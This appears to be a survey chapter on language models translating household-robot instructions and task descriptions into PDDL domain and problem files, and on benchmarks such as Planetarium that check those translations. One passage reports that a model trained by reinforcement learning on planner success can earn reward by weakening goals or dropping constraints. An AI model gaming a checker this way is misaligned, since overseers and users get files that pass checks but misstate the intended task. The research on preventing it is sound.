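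The model also treated impossible instructions as possible. When asked to put two oranges on the table in a scene without oranges, it added two oranges to the list of objects. When asked to put a sliced plate on the table, it wrote a goal in which the plate was sliced, although it answered "No" when asked separately whether a plate can be sliced.

### Checking goals and refusing them

One remedy is to check each part of the goal before planning. *PlanCollabNL* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Canal and colleagues) used GPT-3 to break requests such as "tidy up the room" into subgoals, each consisting of an object, a predicate and a location. A program deleted any subgoal that used a name missing from the domain. GPT-3 then judged whether each remaining subgoal made sense and contributed to the request. This second check would remove a subgoal such as using a mop to clean the fridge.

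On 114 requests, 89% of the subgoals were correct after the first check and 94% after the second. But the second check also removed correct subgoals, and the final lists contained only 84% of the subgoals they should have had. A robot asked to tidy a room could therefore leave a cup on the floor.

Another remedy is to let the model say that PDDL cannot express a goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals in plain English, many of them instructions for testing video games. People without PDDL experience, who had not seen the domain files, wrote more than half. A PDDL goal could express 45 of the 90. The prompt gave the model the domain and the objects, listed reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, and told the model to begin its answer with "Goal cannot be expressed" if it was. Before the researchers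 added those reasons, the models often wrote PDDL goals for inexpressible instructions.

Six models released in 2025 handled between 92% (GPT-4.1) and 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the instructions correctly. Each wrote goals for two to four inexpressible instructions and refused up to three that it could have translated. Only one response had invalid syntax. The test was easier in places because several expressible goals were already close to PDDL, such as a list of which car to park at which kerb, and because any refusal of an inexpressible goal counted as correct, whatever explanation the model gave.

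The 45 inexpressible goals are at least as informative as the scores, because they fail for different reasons:

- Some need a predicate or action that the domain lacks, such as hiding under a staircase.
- Some concern the course of events and not the final state, such as three headshots in a row.
- Some set a time limit, such as gathering 10,000 resources within 20 minutes, in a domain without time.
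- Some compare two possible courses of events, for example whether soldiers are faster to build at a higher technology level.
- One asks for five "tanks" in a game with several kinds of tank.

A richer domain file could fix the first group and some of the second and third. The comparisons need an experiment with two plans, because they are not really requests to reach a state. Asking the user could settle only the last.

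### Four instructions for the kitchen robot

To translate "Put it away," the translator has to decide what "it" refers to, where that object belongs, and whether putting away includes shutting the door. The difficulty lies in interpreting the instruction, since an ordinary PDDL goal can then express the result. For the soup, this is the goal in the original problem file. *CIRRA* (2026), a system for household robots, checks whether every action in an instruction matches exactly one of the robot's skills and whether the location is fully specified. If either check fails, the robot asks a question and offers possible answers, limited to its own skills and the places in the house. For example, it might ask whether the soup should go in the fridge or the cupboard.

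Given the instruction "Bring me something to drink," the translator has to decide what counts as a drink and whether any drink will do. PDDL can express "any drink" with `(exists (?d - drink) (at ?d table))`, if the domain has a type called `drink`. The planner will then choose whichever drink is easiest to fetch, which might be milk when the person wanted water. *SG-CoT* (2026) treats the similar request "Get me something to eat" as ambiguous and as a reason to ask. Asking is right when the person has something in mind, but otherwise it is a nuisance.

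The word "me" is also hard to translate because the kitchen domain doesn't include people. The translator could declare the person, Sam, as a place, but `put` works only on open places, so the problem file would also have to state `(is-open sam)`. A new action for handing something over would be better, but the translator cannot add one when people supply the domain file.

**"Keep the door shut while you work."** An ordinary PDDL goal describes only the last state, so it can require a shut door at the end but not throughout. PDDL3.0 has a constraint for this, `always`, but Fast Downward does not support it. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *OntoPlan*, work around this with a flag. Their system handles instructions such as opening every closed door except the one to the home office. A program adds a fact to the domain that becomes true as soon as any action breaks the condition, and the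 goal requires that fact to be false at the end. In the kitchen, `open-door` could change to this:

```
(:action open-door
  :parameters (?c - container)
  :precondition (hand-empty)
  :effect (and (is-open ?c)
               (when (must-stay-shut ?c) (violated))))
```

The problem file would then list `(must-stay-shut fridge)` in the initial state and add `(not (violated))` to the goal. No action makes `violated` false again, so the final state shows whether the rule was broken at any earlier step. The fridge door also has to be shut at the start, since only the act of opening it sets the flag.

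The translator still has to decide what the speaker meant. Suppose the instruction is to put the soup in the fridge and keep the door closed. If this is translated literally as a ban on opening the door, the problem has no solution. The speaker probably meant that the robot should not leave the door open between items. With soup and milk to put away, the shortest plan opens the fridge once and takes six actions, while closing the door after each item takes eight. Both plans end in the same state, so a goal that describes only the final state allows either one.

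To translate "Tidy up but leave my papers," the translator has to turn "tidy up" into a list of facts about where every stray object should end up. Anything missing from the list stays where it is. "Leave" has at least two meanings. If it means the papers should end up on the table, `(at papers table)` is enough, but a plan may then pick them up and put them back in a different order. If it means the robot must not touch them, the translator needs another flag, this time one that `pick` sets.

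If the problem file's list of objects omits the papers, the planner cannot move them, but it cannot avoid them either, and the robot might put a wet cup on top of them.

### When the translator should ask

All four instructions depend on things the speaker did not say. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) point out that requests like "clean the room" and "organize the desk" leave out the person's preferences, and that vision-language models tend to treat such requests as clear anyway. Their system first asks targeted questions, then turns the answers into detailed instructions about where each object should go.

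*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) defines a stated goal as misaligned with the person's true goal if the robot can carry out some sequence of actions that reaches the stated goal but not the true one. By this definition, `(at soup fridge)` is misaligned if the person also wants the fridge shut.

To test whether models could recover such unstated goals, Sikes and Sreedharan took 500 problems from five competition domains and removed one to five facts from the goal in the robot's version. They gave the models this version and the plan the person expected the robot to follow. None of the four open-weight models asked a question without being told to, which is not very surprising, since the prompt told them to name the goals. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest, found all the missing facts and added no others in 56% of the problems about planetary rovers but only 15%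 of those about satellites. When the prompt told the models to ask questions first, and another language model answered in place of the person, results improved greatly in some domains.

Nam and colleagues built a system on GPT-4o that decides, as an explicit step, whether to ask the user a question. They gave it ten ambiguous instructions, such as a request to bring "the book I was reading yesterday". It reached the intended goal in one case when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions, and in eight when a person answered its questions. For ten impossible requests, including one for a skateboard that was not in the building, it raised the problem with the user nine times and went ahead with a wrong plan once. Ten tasks of each kind are too few for a precise estimate, but the improvement from one to eight is large and required only answers from the user.

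### Buildings with too many objects to list

A problem file for a whole building is much longer than one for a kitchen with three objects. Robots often store a building as a scene graph, a map in which rooms and objects are nodes and relations such as "inside" or "next to" are links. The largest building in the tests by Nam and colleagues has 24 rooms and 1,269 objects. If the kitchen domain treated each room as a place, it would have 31,750 possible facts. A list this long slows the planner down. Long lists can also make the language model less accurate. Balyo and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when their prompt included problem files with many initial facts, so they gave the models only the objects.

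The usual solution is to prune the graph for each task. In *DELTA*, Liu, Palmieri and colleagues (2024) give the model the whole graph and the goal and ask it to keep only the relevant items. They then prompt it to write the problem file from those items. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes two other systems, SayPlan and Clio, that shrink the graph by grouping nodes and removing those the task does not need.

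In Nam and colleagues' system, the model searches the graph for relevant objects instead of receiving all of it. A program then builds the problem file from the objects named in the goal, the containers and surfaces linked to them, the connections between rooms, and the robot's state. The researchers also tested a version that put the entire scene into the prompt. In the largest buildings, both versions succeeded on 84% of tasks, but the full-scene version used about 73,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per task instead of about 20,000. Including the full scene may have done little harm to accuracy because a program wrote the initial state in both versions.

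Pruning can also remove something that matters. If a chair blocks the fridge and the pruned graph leaves it out, the planner will send the robot into the chair. *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (Sakçak and Verdoja, 2026) gives two conditions for a smaller graph to be good enough. The first is that every action still has a single outcome after merging and pruning. If the map merged the fridge and the cupboard into one node called "storage", opening "storage" might or might not expose the milk, depending on which door the robot opened. The second is that any plan that achieves the task in the small graph also works in the full one. The graph without the chair fails this condition, and checking it requires knowledge of the full graph.

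## Having a language model write the domain file

The translators in the previous section could only use what a person had put in the domain file. The robot could not hand Sam a drink, because the kitchen domain has no action for it. If a language model could write the domain file as well, the robot's owner would only have to describe the kitchen in English.

Domain files are harder to get right because their parts depend on one another. In the kitchen domain, opening and closing a door require `(hand-empty)`, `pick` deletes it, and `put` restores it. If `put` did not restore it, the robot could never close the fridge after putting the soup in, and the problem would have no solution. Predicate names also have to match. If a model wrote `holding` in `pick` and `gripping` in `put`, each action would look fine on its own, but no action would make `gripping` true.

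An error in the domain file can affect every request, whereas an error in a problem file affects only one. If `open-door` lacked the precondition `(hand-empty)`, the planner could have the robot pick up the soup first and then try to open the fridge with a full gripper. That plan has four steps, as many as the correct one, so the planner might return either, and the error could go unnoticed for many requests.

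A wrong type can cause similar trouble. In the kitchen domain, `close-door` accepts only containers. If a model wrote `place` there instead, the planner could "close" the counter, and it would do so if someone asked the robot to leave everything shut. The planner would then treat the counter as unusable, and no action could reopen it because `open-door` accepts only containers.

### One action at a time

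In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write one action per prompt. Each prompt described the domain and the action in English and listed the predicates GPT-4 had created so far. GPT-4 wrote the action's parameters, preconditions and effects, and defined any new predicates it needed, which were added to the list for the next prompt. In the kitchen, it might define `is-open` while writing `open-door` and then reuse it in `pick`.

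The first actions the model writes can't use predicates that it invents later. GPT-4 might write `open-door` before it has defined a predicate for an empty hand. The method therefore goes through all the actions a second time with the complete list of predicates.

After GPT-4 drafts the domain file, a program checks the syntax and returns its error messages to GPT-4 for correction. GPT-4 then describes the file in English, a person points out mistakes in plain language, and GPT-4 edits the PDDL. The person needs to understand the setting, such as a kitchen, but doesn't have to know PDDL. In Household, one of the test domains, the robot has a single gripper, so it can't open a fridge door while holding a mug. Someone could state that rule in one sentence, and GPT-4 would turn it into a precondition like `(hand-empty)`.

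The other two domains came from planning competitions: Logistics, about delivering packages, and Tyreworld, about changing tyres.

| Domain | Actions | Errors in GPT-4's file |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 53 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 4 |
| Logistics | 6 | 2 |

Only 3 of the 59 errors were syntax errors. Household had more than two errors per action, while the competition domains had about one error for every three actions. Memorization may explain part of the difference, since the competition files are public and GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. With the corrected files, the method solved 48 planning tasks.

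People correct the domain once, before planning, so they don't have to inspect every plan. But they read GPT-4's English description of the file, so they would miss any error that the description leaves out.

Some later studies gave the model less to do. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024) kept the action-by-action prompts but supplied the list of predicates. *Language Models can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (2024) supplied everything except the preconditions and effects. These tests measure how well a model fills in actions, but not whether it can invent predicates that all the actions share.

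### Complete files from ordinary descriptions

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, asked models to write both the domain and problem files, given only a description and the names and parameters of the actions. They used 100 problems in each domain and wrote the descriptions in up to three styles. The heavily templated style lists every precondition and effect, almost as PDDL does. The moderately templated style states the same rules in fuller sentences. The natural style gives only general rules, such as that the arm can move one block at a time, and leaves the model to infer the rest.

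The table shows how many of the 100 Blocksworld problems each model solved. A plan counted only if it worked in the correct domain. The last column gives the score when the model wrote the plan itself from the natural description.

| Model | Natural | Moderately templated | Heavily templated | Own plan, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 5 | 59 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 67 | 89 | 33 |
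| o3-mini | 68 | 70 | 94 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 75 | 84 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

GPT-4o mini succeeded 59 times when the description was nearly PDDL and 3 times when it was not. Templated tests can therefore greatly overstate how well a model would handle a householder's description. The stronger models' scores fell much less. All of them scored close to zero on Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with 12 actions and 13 predicates, even with heavily templated descriptions.

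In a sample of failures that Huang and Zhang examined by hand, GPT-4o's most common errors were in the problem file. This seems to contradict the idea that domain files are harder, but Blocksworld has only four actions and is very well known. The natural descriptions also left out facts that people take for granted, such as that the top block in a stack has nothing on it, and the models often left them out too. The missing `(is-open counter)` in the kitchen is the same kind of error.

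The pattern reversed in a version of Blocksworld that replaced every name with an unrelated word. The heavily templated descriptions listed all the initial facts, and most of the remaining errors were in the domain file. GPT-4o still solved 70 of the 100 problems by writing PDDL, but none by planning directly, so it did not need familiar names to write the files.

### What parsers and planners catch

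The easiest feedback to get comes from a parser, the program that reads the file's syntax. It catches undeclared names and misspelt keywords, such as the `:preconditions` that several open-weight models wrote instead of `:precondition`. But it would have caught few of the errors that Guan and colleagues counted.

Other programs check whether the parts of a file fit together. *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (2024) describes automatic consistency checks whose results go back to the model as explanations. Such a check could report that `put` requires `gripping` but no action makes it true. It can't detect a missing `(hand-empty)` precondition, because a domain in which robots open doors with full hands is still consistent.

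A planner often finds a plan even when the domain file contains errors. Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, deleted random terms from the preconditions and effects of correct domain files from 15 environments. The planner failed to find a plan in an average of 14% of cases after one deletion and about 30% after three. Removing a precondition can never make a solvable problem unsolvable, since every plan that worked before still works.

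As with problem files, a failed search does not show which part of the domain file is wrong, but the planner's log can help. For example, Fast Downward records which actions it discarded because their preconditions could never hold. In the `gripping` case, it would discard every `put` action.

Fixing these errors does not guarantee success. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), models wrote and updated the domain and problem files while exploring the rooms of a text game. In the version with eleven rooms, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 27 of the 38 errors the planner reported but finished only 6 of 20 games. GPT-4.1 fixed 8 of 22 errors and also finished 6 games.

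### Known plans and trial runs

To catch rules that are too loose or too strict, a system needs evidence about the real task. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, compared two kinds. One is a plan already known to work. A validator runs it in the generated domain and reports the first action that fails, or a goal the plan does not reach. The other is a landmark, a set of actions at least one of which must appear in every correct plan. In the soup problem, every correct plan includes `(open-door fridge)`, so if the generated domain allows a plan without it, the domain is wrong.

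The researchers scored each generated domain file by averaging the share of the correct domain's plans that work in the generated domain and the share of the generated domain's plans that work in the correct one. A low first share means the generated file is too strict, and a low second share means it is too permissive.

They ran each method 20 times on each of eight domains, some of them new and so absent from the models' training data. Although the system accepted only files that parsed, GPT-5 mini without further feedback reached a perfect score in only 17 of 160 runs. Feedback from landmarks raised this to 35. GPT-5 nano improved from 30 to 46 with feedback from known plans and a search over which message to send next. When GPT-5 mini received both kinds of feedback and used the search, it produced a perfect file at least once in every domain, though only once in 20 runs for one of two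 Pac-Man variants. Someone without the correct domain would not know which of the 20 files to keep.

Trial runs in the environment are more informative. Mahdavi and colleagues use random sequences of actions, which they call exploration walks. They take sequences that the environment allows and try them in the generated domain, which exposes rules that are too strict. They also take sequences that the generated domain allows and try them in the environment, which exposes rules that are too loose. If *a* and *b* are the shares of walks that succeed in the two directions, the overall score is

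2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

A file that allowed every action would get *a* = 1 and *b* close to 0. The plain average would be about one half, but this formula gives a score close to 0.

Random walks would find the missing `(hand-empty)` fairly quickly. At the start of the soup problem, the faulty file allows three actions: opening the fridge, closing it (although it is already closed) and picking up the soup. After picking up the soup, the robot can put it back or open the fridge. In one of every six two-step walks, the robot therefore tries to open the fridge with a full gripper, and the action fails in the environment. The table compares the checks on five possible errors in the kitchen domain, using only the soup problem. A dash means the check has no usable file or plan.

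| Error in the domain file | Parser | Planner | Known plan | Landmarks | Trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `put` uses an undeclared predicate | caught | – | – | – | – |
| `put` requires `gripping`, which no action adds | missed | caught | caught | – | caught |
| `put` lacks `(is-open ?p)` | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| `open-door` lacks `(hand-empty)` | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |
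| `close-door` accepts any place | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |

The known plan misses the last three errors because it is correct, and a file that is too permissive still allows it.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the walks with GPT-4 on ten domains with ten problems each and kept the best of four attempts. The model solved 34% of the problems when it wrote one version of each file and revised it after feedback, compared with 29% when it wrote the plans itself. The rate rose to 66% when the model wrote five versions of the problem file and ten versions of the domain file per round, and the system kept the ones with the best walk scores.

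A perfect walk score did not always lead to working plans. In Barman, the best files agreed with the environment on every walk but solved none of the problems. The walks had at most ten steps, so they probably rarely reached the later stages of mixing a cocktail.

Sampling many candidates also requires a good way to choose among them. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) adapted an earlier system, VML_PDDL, so that a language model scored the candidates itself. Nothing outside the model checked the syntax, and 52 of the 106 results did not parse. Only 35% of the problems ended with a working plan.

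### Agents that test their own files

Laule and colleagues built an agent that works on PDDL the way a programmer works on code. It can create, read and edit the domain and problem files, check the syntax, run Fast Downward and ask for comments on the resulting plan. It decides which tool to use next and can take up to 50 steps. The editing tool rejects any edit that would break the syntax.

The comments come from a second prompt to the same language model, acting as a critic. It receives the English descriptions and the plan but not the PDDL, so that it judges whether the steps make sense rather than how tidy the file looks. If the kitchen plan had the robot open the fridge while holding the soup, the critic might generate a comment that the robot has only one gripper. The critic can catch a missing precondition without access to the correct domain, but only if the description mentions the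 rule or the model supplies it.

The researchers tested the agent on 106 problems from four domains: Hanoi, Elevator, Satellite and a new one about sorting coloured rings on pegs. The descriptions gave the objects, initial state, goal and names of the actions, but no predicates, preconditions or effects. A simulator that the agent never saw then ran the final plans. This is a stricter test than Text2World, a 2025 benchmark that covers more domains than earlier ones. Laule and colleagues note that Text2World supplies descriptions of the predicates and does not run the plans.

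| System, with DeepSeek v4 Flash (August 2026) | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 89.6% |
| PDDLCoder without the critic | 68.9% |
| PDDLCoder with only the file tools | 64.2% |
| PDDLCoder's tools in a fixed order | 56.6% |
| NL2Plan, an earlier system with fixed stages | 45.3% |
| The model's own plans | 74.5% |

Removing the critic cut success on the ring-sorting problems from 93% to 40%. Without it, the files often allowed the robot to move a ring that lay under another one. Running the same tools in a fixed order did worse than using an agent, perhaps because an agent can return to the same fault several times. NL2Plan commented on the plan only once, so it could not check whether its repair had worked. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

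The results also depend heavily on the model. With the same tools, Gemma 4 31B solved 61% of the problems and gpt-oss-120b 53%, while Llama 4 Scout solved none and failed to write valid PDDL in 99 of 106 cases. Gemma usually wrote valid files, but its critic often failed to detect faulty plans. All six models were open-weight, and stronger commercial models may do better.

### Valid in the files, wrong in the simulator

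An agent that tests its plans only against files it wrote may repeat the mistakes in those files. In *LAPI(S)2*, Musumeci, Drid and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their system, demonstrated at the ICAPS planning conference, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the domain file, checks that the file covers the task, and then writes a problem file using only the names in the domain. It also checks for preconditions that nothing can satisfy and actions that can never run. During repairs, the prompts tell the model not to change the initial state, so that it doesn't make the problem easier.

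They tested the system on 20 problems from each of the seven domains used in LLM+P. As they added checks, the share of problems with a plan valid under the model's own files rose from 76% to 100%. In a simulator with the correct rules, only 73% of the plans worked, even though the system had used feedback from that simulator to revise its files. The rate was 90% in Blocksworld, Grippers and Barman, but 45% in Tyreworld and 35% in Storage.

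The comparison with other systems in the same test is less informative. All of them scored 0% in the simulator, even LLM+P, which receives the correct domain file. The cause is probably a mismatch in the set-up, such as names the simulator did not recognise, rather than every plan being bad.

A household robot rarely has a simulator with the correct rules. *SPAR* (2025) notes that feedback methods often assume access to the true environment. Its system, which writes domain files for drones, instead retrieves similar examples and puts them in the prompt. A household robot could try actions in the real kitchen, as Mahdavi and colleagues suggest for robots whose recognition and control are accurate enough. But a real trial can fail for reasons unrelated to the domain file. If the robot fails to open the fridge, the file may lack a precondition, or the gripper may have slipped off the handle.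 If the gripper slipped, the model could add an unnecessary precondition, and the planner would then avoid an action the robot can perform.

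## Testing whether a translation is correct

Musumeci and colleagues found that a plan can be valid under the files a model wrote and still fail in a simulator. This happens because the two tests apply different standards of correctness. Researchers use four standards, each stricter than the last.

| Standard | Who or what applies it | A soup problem file that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The file parses | A parser | One with a missing bracket |
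| A planner finds a plan | Fast Downward or a similar program | One that omits `(is-open counter)` |
| The plan is valid | A validator | None, unless the planner has a bug |
| The file states the task that the speaker meant | A person, or a comparison with a correct file | One that omits `(not (is-open fridge))` from the goal |

The file in the bottom row passes the first three tests with a three-step plan that leaves the fridge open.

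Most of this research checks plans with VAL, a validator that the International Planning Competition has also used. If VAL reads the same domain and problem files as a sound planner, it can only confirm the planner's result. In experiments by Rosa and colleagues, the share of files for which the planner found a plan equalled the share with a plan that passed VAL, in every setting and for all three models.

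VAL is more useful when it checks the plan against a different problem file from the one the planner used. Given the correct problem file and the three-step plan, it would report that the goal is not met. But a single plan can pass by luck. Suppose the kitchen also has a cupboard, and the model's goal is only that the soup be in some closed container. If the planner happens to choose the fridge, the plan passes under the correct file even though the model's goal is wrong.

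Planner success is an attractive training signal because it needs no human labels. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly when Fast Downward could solve the files it had written. They warn that a model can earn this reward by weakening goals or removing constraints. Their trained model solved 70.8% of problems in four domains, but only 66.3% with files faithful to the description. They argue that using mostly the same parameters to write, judge and repair files makes the reward harder for the model to exploit.

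### How Planetarium compares two problem files

Automatically checking a translation against the strictest standard requires a correct file, called a reference, and a way to tell whether the translated file states the same problem. Comparing the text is not enough, because two files can state the same problem with different names, facts in a different order, or different amounts of detail in the goal.

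*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines two problems as equivalent if a one-to-one matching between their facts turns the initial state, goal states and actions of one into those of the other. Both problem files use the same domain file, so the predicates stay fixed and only the objects need matching. A file that calls the soup `can1` throughout can therefore be equivalent to one that calls it `soup`.

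Their program checks this in four steps:

1. It turns each file into two graphs, one for the initial state and one for the goal. Every object and every fact becomes a node. The fact `(at soup counter)` has a link to `soup`, labelled as its first argument, and a link to `counter`, labelled as its second.
2. It settles the easy cases. If the files have different numbers of objects, or their initial graphs don't match, the problems are not equivalent. If the graphs already match in full, they are.
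3. Otherwise, it completes each goal by adding every fact that must be true in all the goal states the robot can reach.
4. It joins each initial graph to its completed goal graph and looks for an isomorphism, a matching of nodes that preserves all the links and labels.

Planetarium doesn't cover the kitchen, and its goals contain no negated facts, but the same reasoning applies. Compare three files with the same initial state:

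| File | Goal | Reachable states that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | `(at soup fridge)`, `(not (is-open fridge))` | 1 |
| A | `(at soup fridge)`, `(not (is-open fridge))`, `(hand-empty)` | 1 |
| B | `(at soup fridge)` | 2 |

The reference goal has no condition on the robot's hand, but the soup is the only item, so the hand must be empty whenever the soup is in the fridge. Completing the goal therefore adds `(hand-empty)`. It also adds `(is-open counter)`, because nothing can close the counter. File A's completed goal is identical, so the two files are equivalent. File B's goal holds in two reachable states, one with the door open and one with it shut. Completion adds nothing about the door, so file B's graph doesn't match the reference's.

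Whether the files are equivalent depends on the whole problem. If there were also milk on the counter, the robot could put the soup away, shut the fridge and then pick up the milk. The resulting state would meet the reference goal but not the goal in file A, so the files would no longer be equivalent.

Completing goals is the hard part, because it depends on which states are reachable. Zuo and colleagues wrote rules for this by hand for three domains (Blocks World, Gripper and a simplified Floor Tile). In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, one rule is that if the goal puts every ball in a room, any gripper it does not mention must be free. They proved that the whole procedure gives the right answer under their definition. A comparison takes about 12 milliseconds on a laptop.

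### When any blocks will do

Some instructions do not specify which objects to use. Suppose there are three blocks, with `b1` on `b2` and `b3` on the table, and the instruction is to build a tower of three. The blocks can form six different towers, all correct, but a reference file has to name one of them. The joined graph would then reject the other five, because the blocks can be told apart by their positions in the initial state.

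When a task asks for a tower of three blocks in any order, Planetarium compares the initial graphs and the goal graphs separately. All six orders give the same goal graph, so all six pass. Someone has to mark in advance which tasks to treat this way. For an instruction to turn a particular stack upside down, Planetarium has to compare graphs that join the initial and goal states, because the final order of the blocks depends on their starting order.

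Ignoring names causes a problem for robots even with the joined graph. Suppose the soup and the milk are both on the counter, the instruction is to put the soup in the fridge, and the model writes `(at milk fridge)` as the goal. Swapping the two names turns this file into the reference, since nothing else distinguishes soup from milk. The files are equivalent by Planetarium's definition, but the robot would put away the milk. A test for robots would have to keep the names fixed for any objects that the system has already linked to real things.

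### Scores on Planetarium

Zuo and colleagues generated the dataset's 145,918 pairs of descriptions and problem files from templates. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarise a state, for example by saying that all the blocks are in one tower.

In the original test, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. The researchers also fine-tuned open-weight models, training them further on the dataset's own examples. The best of these, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2% equivalence, the highest of any model tested.

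Some failures had little to do with understanding the description. The models often added object types to Blocks World and Gripper files, although the domain files in the prompt had none, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored the added types. Many published versions of these domains use types, so the models were probably copying a convention from their training data.

Newer models do much better. The table shows Rosa and colleagues' results on 60 Planetarium problems without a worked example. The last column shows how often a file had exactly the same facts as the reference once the objects had matching names.

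| Model | Parses | Solvable | Equivalent | Same facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 65% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% |

Repair explains little of the newer models' success, since 93% of GPT-5.5's first drafts and 97% of Opus 4.7's were already equivalent. The sample is small, but the rise from GPT-4o's 24.8% is much too large to be chance. Planetarium became known for showing a gap between the share of files that are solvable and the share that are correct, and that gap has nearly closed on its own three domains.

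The table also shows why completing goals matters. All of Opus 4.7's files encoded the right problem, but a plain comparison of facts would have marked 23% of them wrong.

### Comparing two domain files

Two domain files can differ in their actions, so matching objects is not enough to compare them. The most direct measure counts the preconditions and effects that differ. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* describes this measure but rejects it because some differences change nothing. In the kitchen, adding the precondition `(not (holding ?i))` to `pick` doesn't change when the robot can pick up an item, since an item at a place is never in the robot's hand. Removing `(hand-empty)` from `open-door` is also a single difference, but it lets the robot open the fridge with a full gripper.

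The researchers proposed instead testing whether the two files accept the same plans. For a few problems, a planner lists many plans under each domain file, and VAL checks them under the other. Oswald and colleagues later scored domain files with a two-way average based on this test.

Take the kitchen domain without `(hand-empty)` in `open-door`, and consider only the shortest plans for the soup problem. The correct file has one four-step plan, which also works in the faulty file. The faulty file has two: the correct plan, and one in which the robot picks up the soup before opening the fridge. Only the first works in the correct file, so the score is

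½ × (1/1 + 1/2) = 75%

In the 2024 tests, which covered seven models and nine domains, the best model was LLaMA-2-70B, with about 25% of its outputs passing in both directions. Each test put a single generated action into an otherwise correct domain file, so the score for complete files would probably have been lower. A planner found plans for about half of the outputs, but only half of those passed, so counting every solvable file as correct would have doubled the score.

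Two domain files that describe the same rules always pass this test, but files that describe different rules can pass it too. The researchers used two problems per domain and the 100 lowest-cost plans for each. If a model left `(hand-empty)` out of the preconditions of `pick`, the faulty file would match the correct one on every problem with a single item, because nothing is left to pick up once that item is in the gripper. In a problem with soup and milk, the robot would try to pick up the milk while holding the soup. To find such cases, the researchers suggest looking first at files that pass but differ from the reference in many conditions.

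The test can also be too strict. It only works if both files use the same names for actions and for the predicates in the problem files, so a model that described the kitchen with different actions would fail even if its rules were right. NL-pddlgym, a benchmark of 711 problems in 23 domains by Laule and colleagues, avoids part of this difficulty by running the final plan in a simulator, so any set of predicates is acceptable if the plan works. But the simulation checks only the plan the planner returned, so it can miss an error such as the faulty `open-door`.

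### Larger benchmarks with weaker tests

Planetarium's narrow coverage has led researchers to build larger benchmarks, but these do not test for equivalence. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced NL-PDDL-Bench, which covers 13 domains and problems with up to 40 objects. They generated about 1.7 million pairs from templates and kept the roughly 460,000 that Fast Downward could solve.

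The benchmark has four measures. The first two test whether the model's file parses and whether a planner can solve it. The third divides the number of facts the file shares with the reference by the number that appear in either. The fourth compares the plans for the two files, ignoring harmless differences in the order of steps.

Counting the facts a translation shares with a reference is a poor test of correctness. The soup reference has three initial facts and two goal conditions. A file that omits the closed door from the goal matches four of the five and scores 80%. A file that omits `(is-open counter)` also scores 80%, but it has no solution. Comparing plans is more informative, although the tolerance determines whether a three-step plan counts as close enough to the correct four-step one.

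Fine-tuning greatly improved some small models. The solvable share for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 9.7% to 80.1% and its fact overlap from 53% to 83%, but GPT-OSS-20B got worse on all four measures.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent with its formulas. Llama's final version produced parseable files for 84.9% of the problems, and the paper reports that 80.7% of those files were solvable. At most about 69% of its plans could therefore agree with the reference, but the paper reports 81.2%. This makes the scores more useful for comparing versions of a model than as absolute rates.

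In a paper at an ICAPS 2026 workshop, Rosa and colleagues also tested problems with numbers and durations. They found that 98% of GPT-5.5's files passed every check that did not need a reference, but only 7% had the same facts and objective as the reference. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93% and 25%. Planetarium's rules don't cover these domains, so nobody knows how many of the mismatched files were wrong and how many stated the same problem differently. At least some were wrong. For example, one description required a rover to recharge as few times as possible, but GPT-4.1 mini wrote a solvable file that left out this objective.

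### Tests without a reference file

When someone tells a household robot to put the soup away, there is no correct problem file to compare the translation with. If there were, the robot would not need a translation. The equivalence test and the comparison with a correct domain file therefore cannot be used. A high benchmark score shows how reliable a model usually is on similar descriptions, but not whether a particular file is correct.

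Writing a reference translation is also harder for ordinary requests than for benchmark descriptions. People would disagree about the right goal for "clean up the kitchen", and half of the goals that Balyo and colleagues collected had no PDDL version.

A system without a reference can still use a parser, a planner and a validator. Rosa and colleagues added a critic, GPT-4.1 mini, that compares the file with the description. They tested it against their own judgments of 24 files, and it agreed with them on 13. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files, including the one without the rover's objective, and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. In one rejection, it assumed that a crate on top of another could not be "clear", although a crate is "clear" whenever nothing is on top of it.

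Wrong criticism can also damage a correct file. On depot, logistics and satellite problems, 67% of GPT-4.1 mini's first drafts matched the reference, but only 57% did after repair. The critics for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 accepted nearly every file, and the researchers did not check those judgments by hand.

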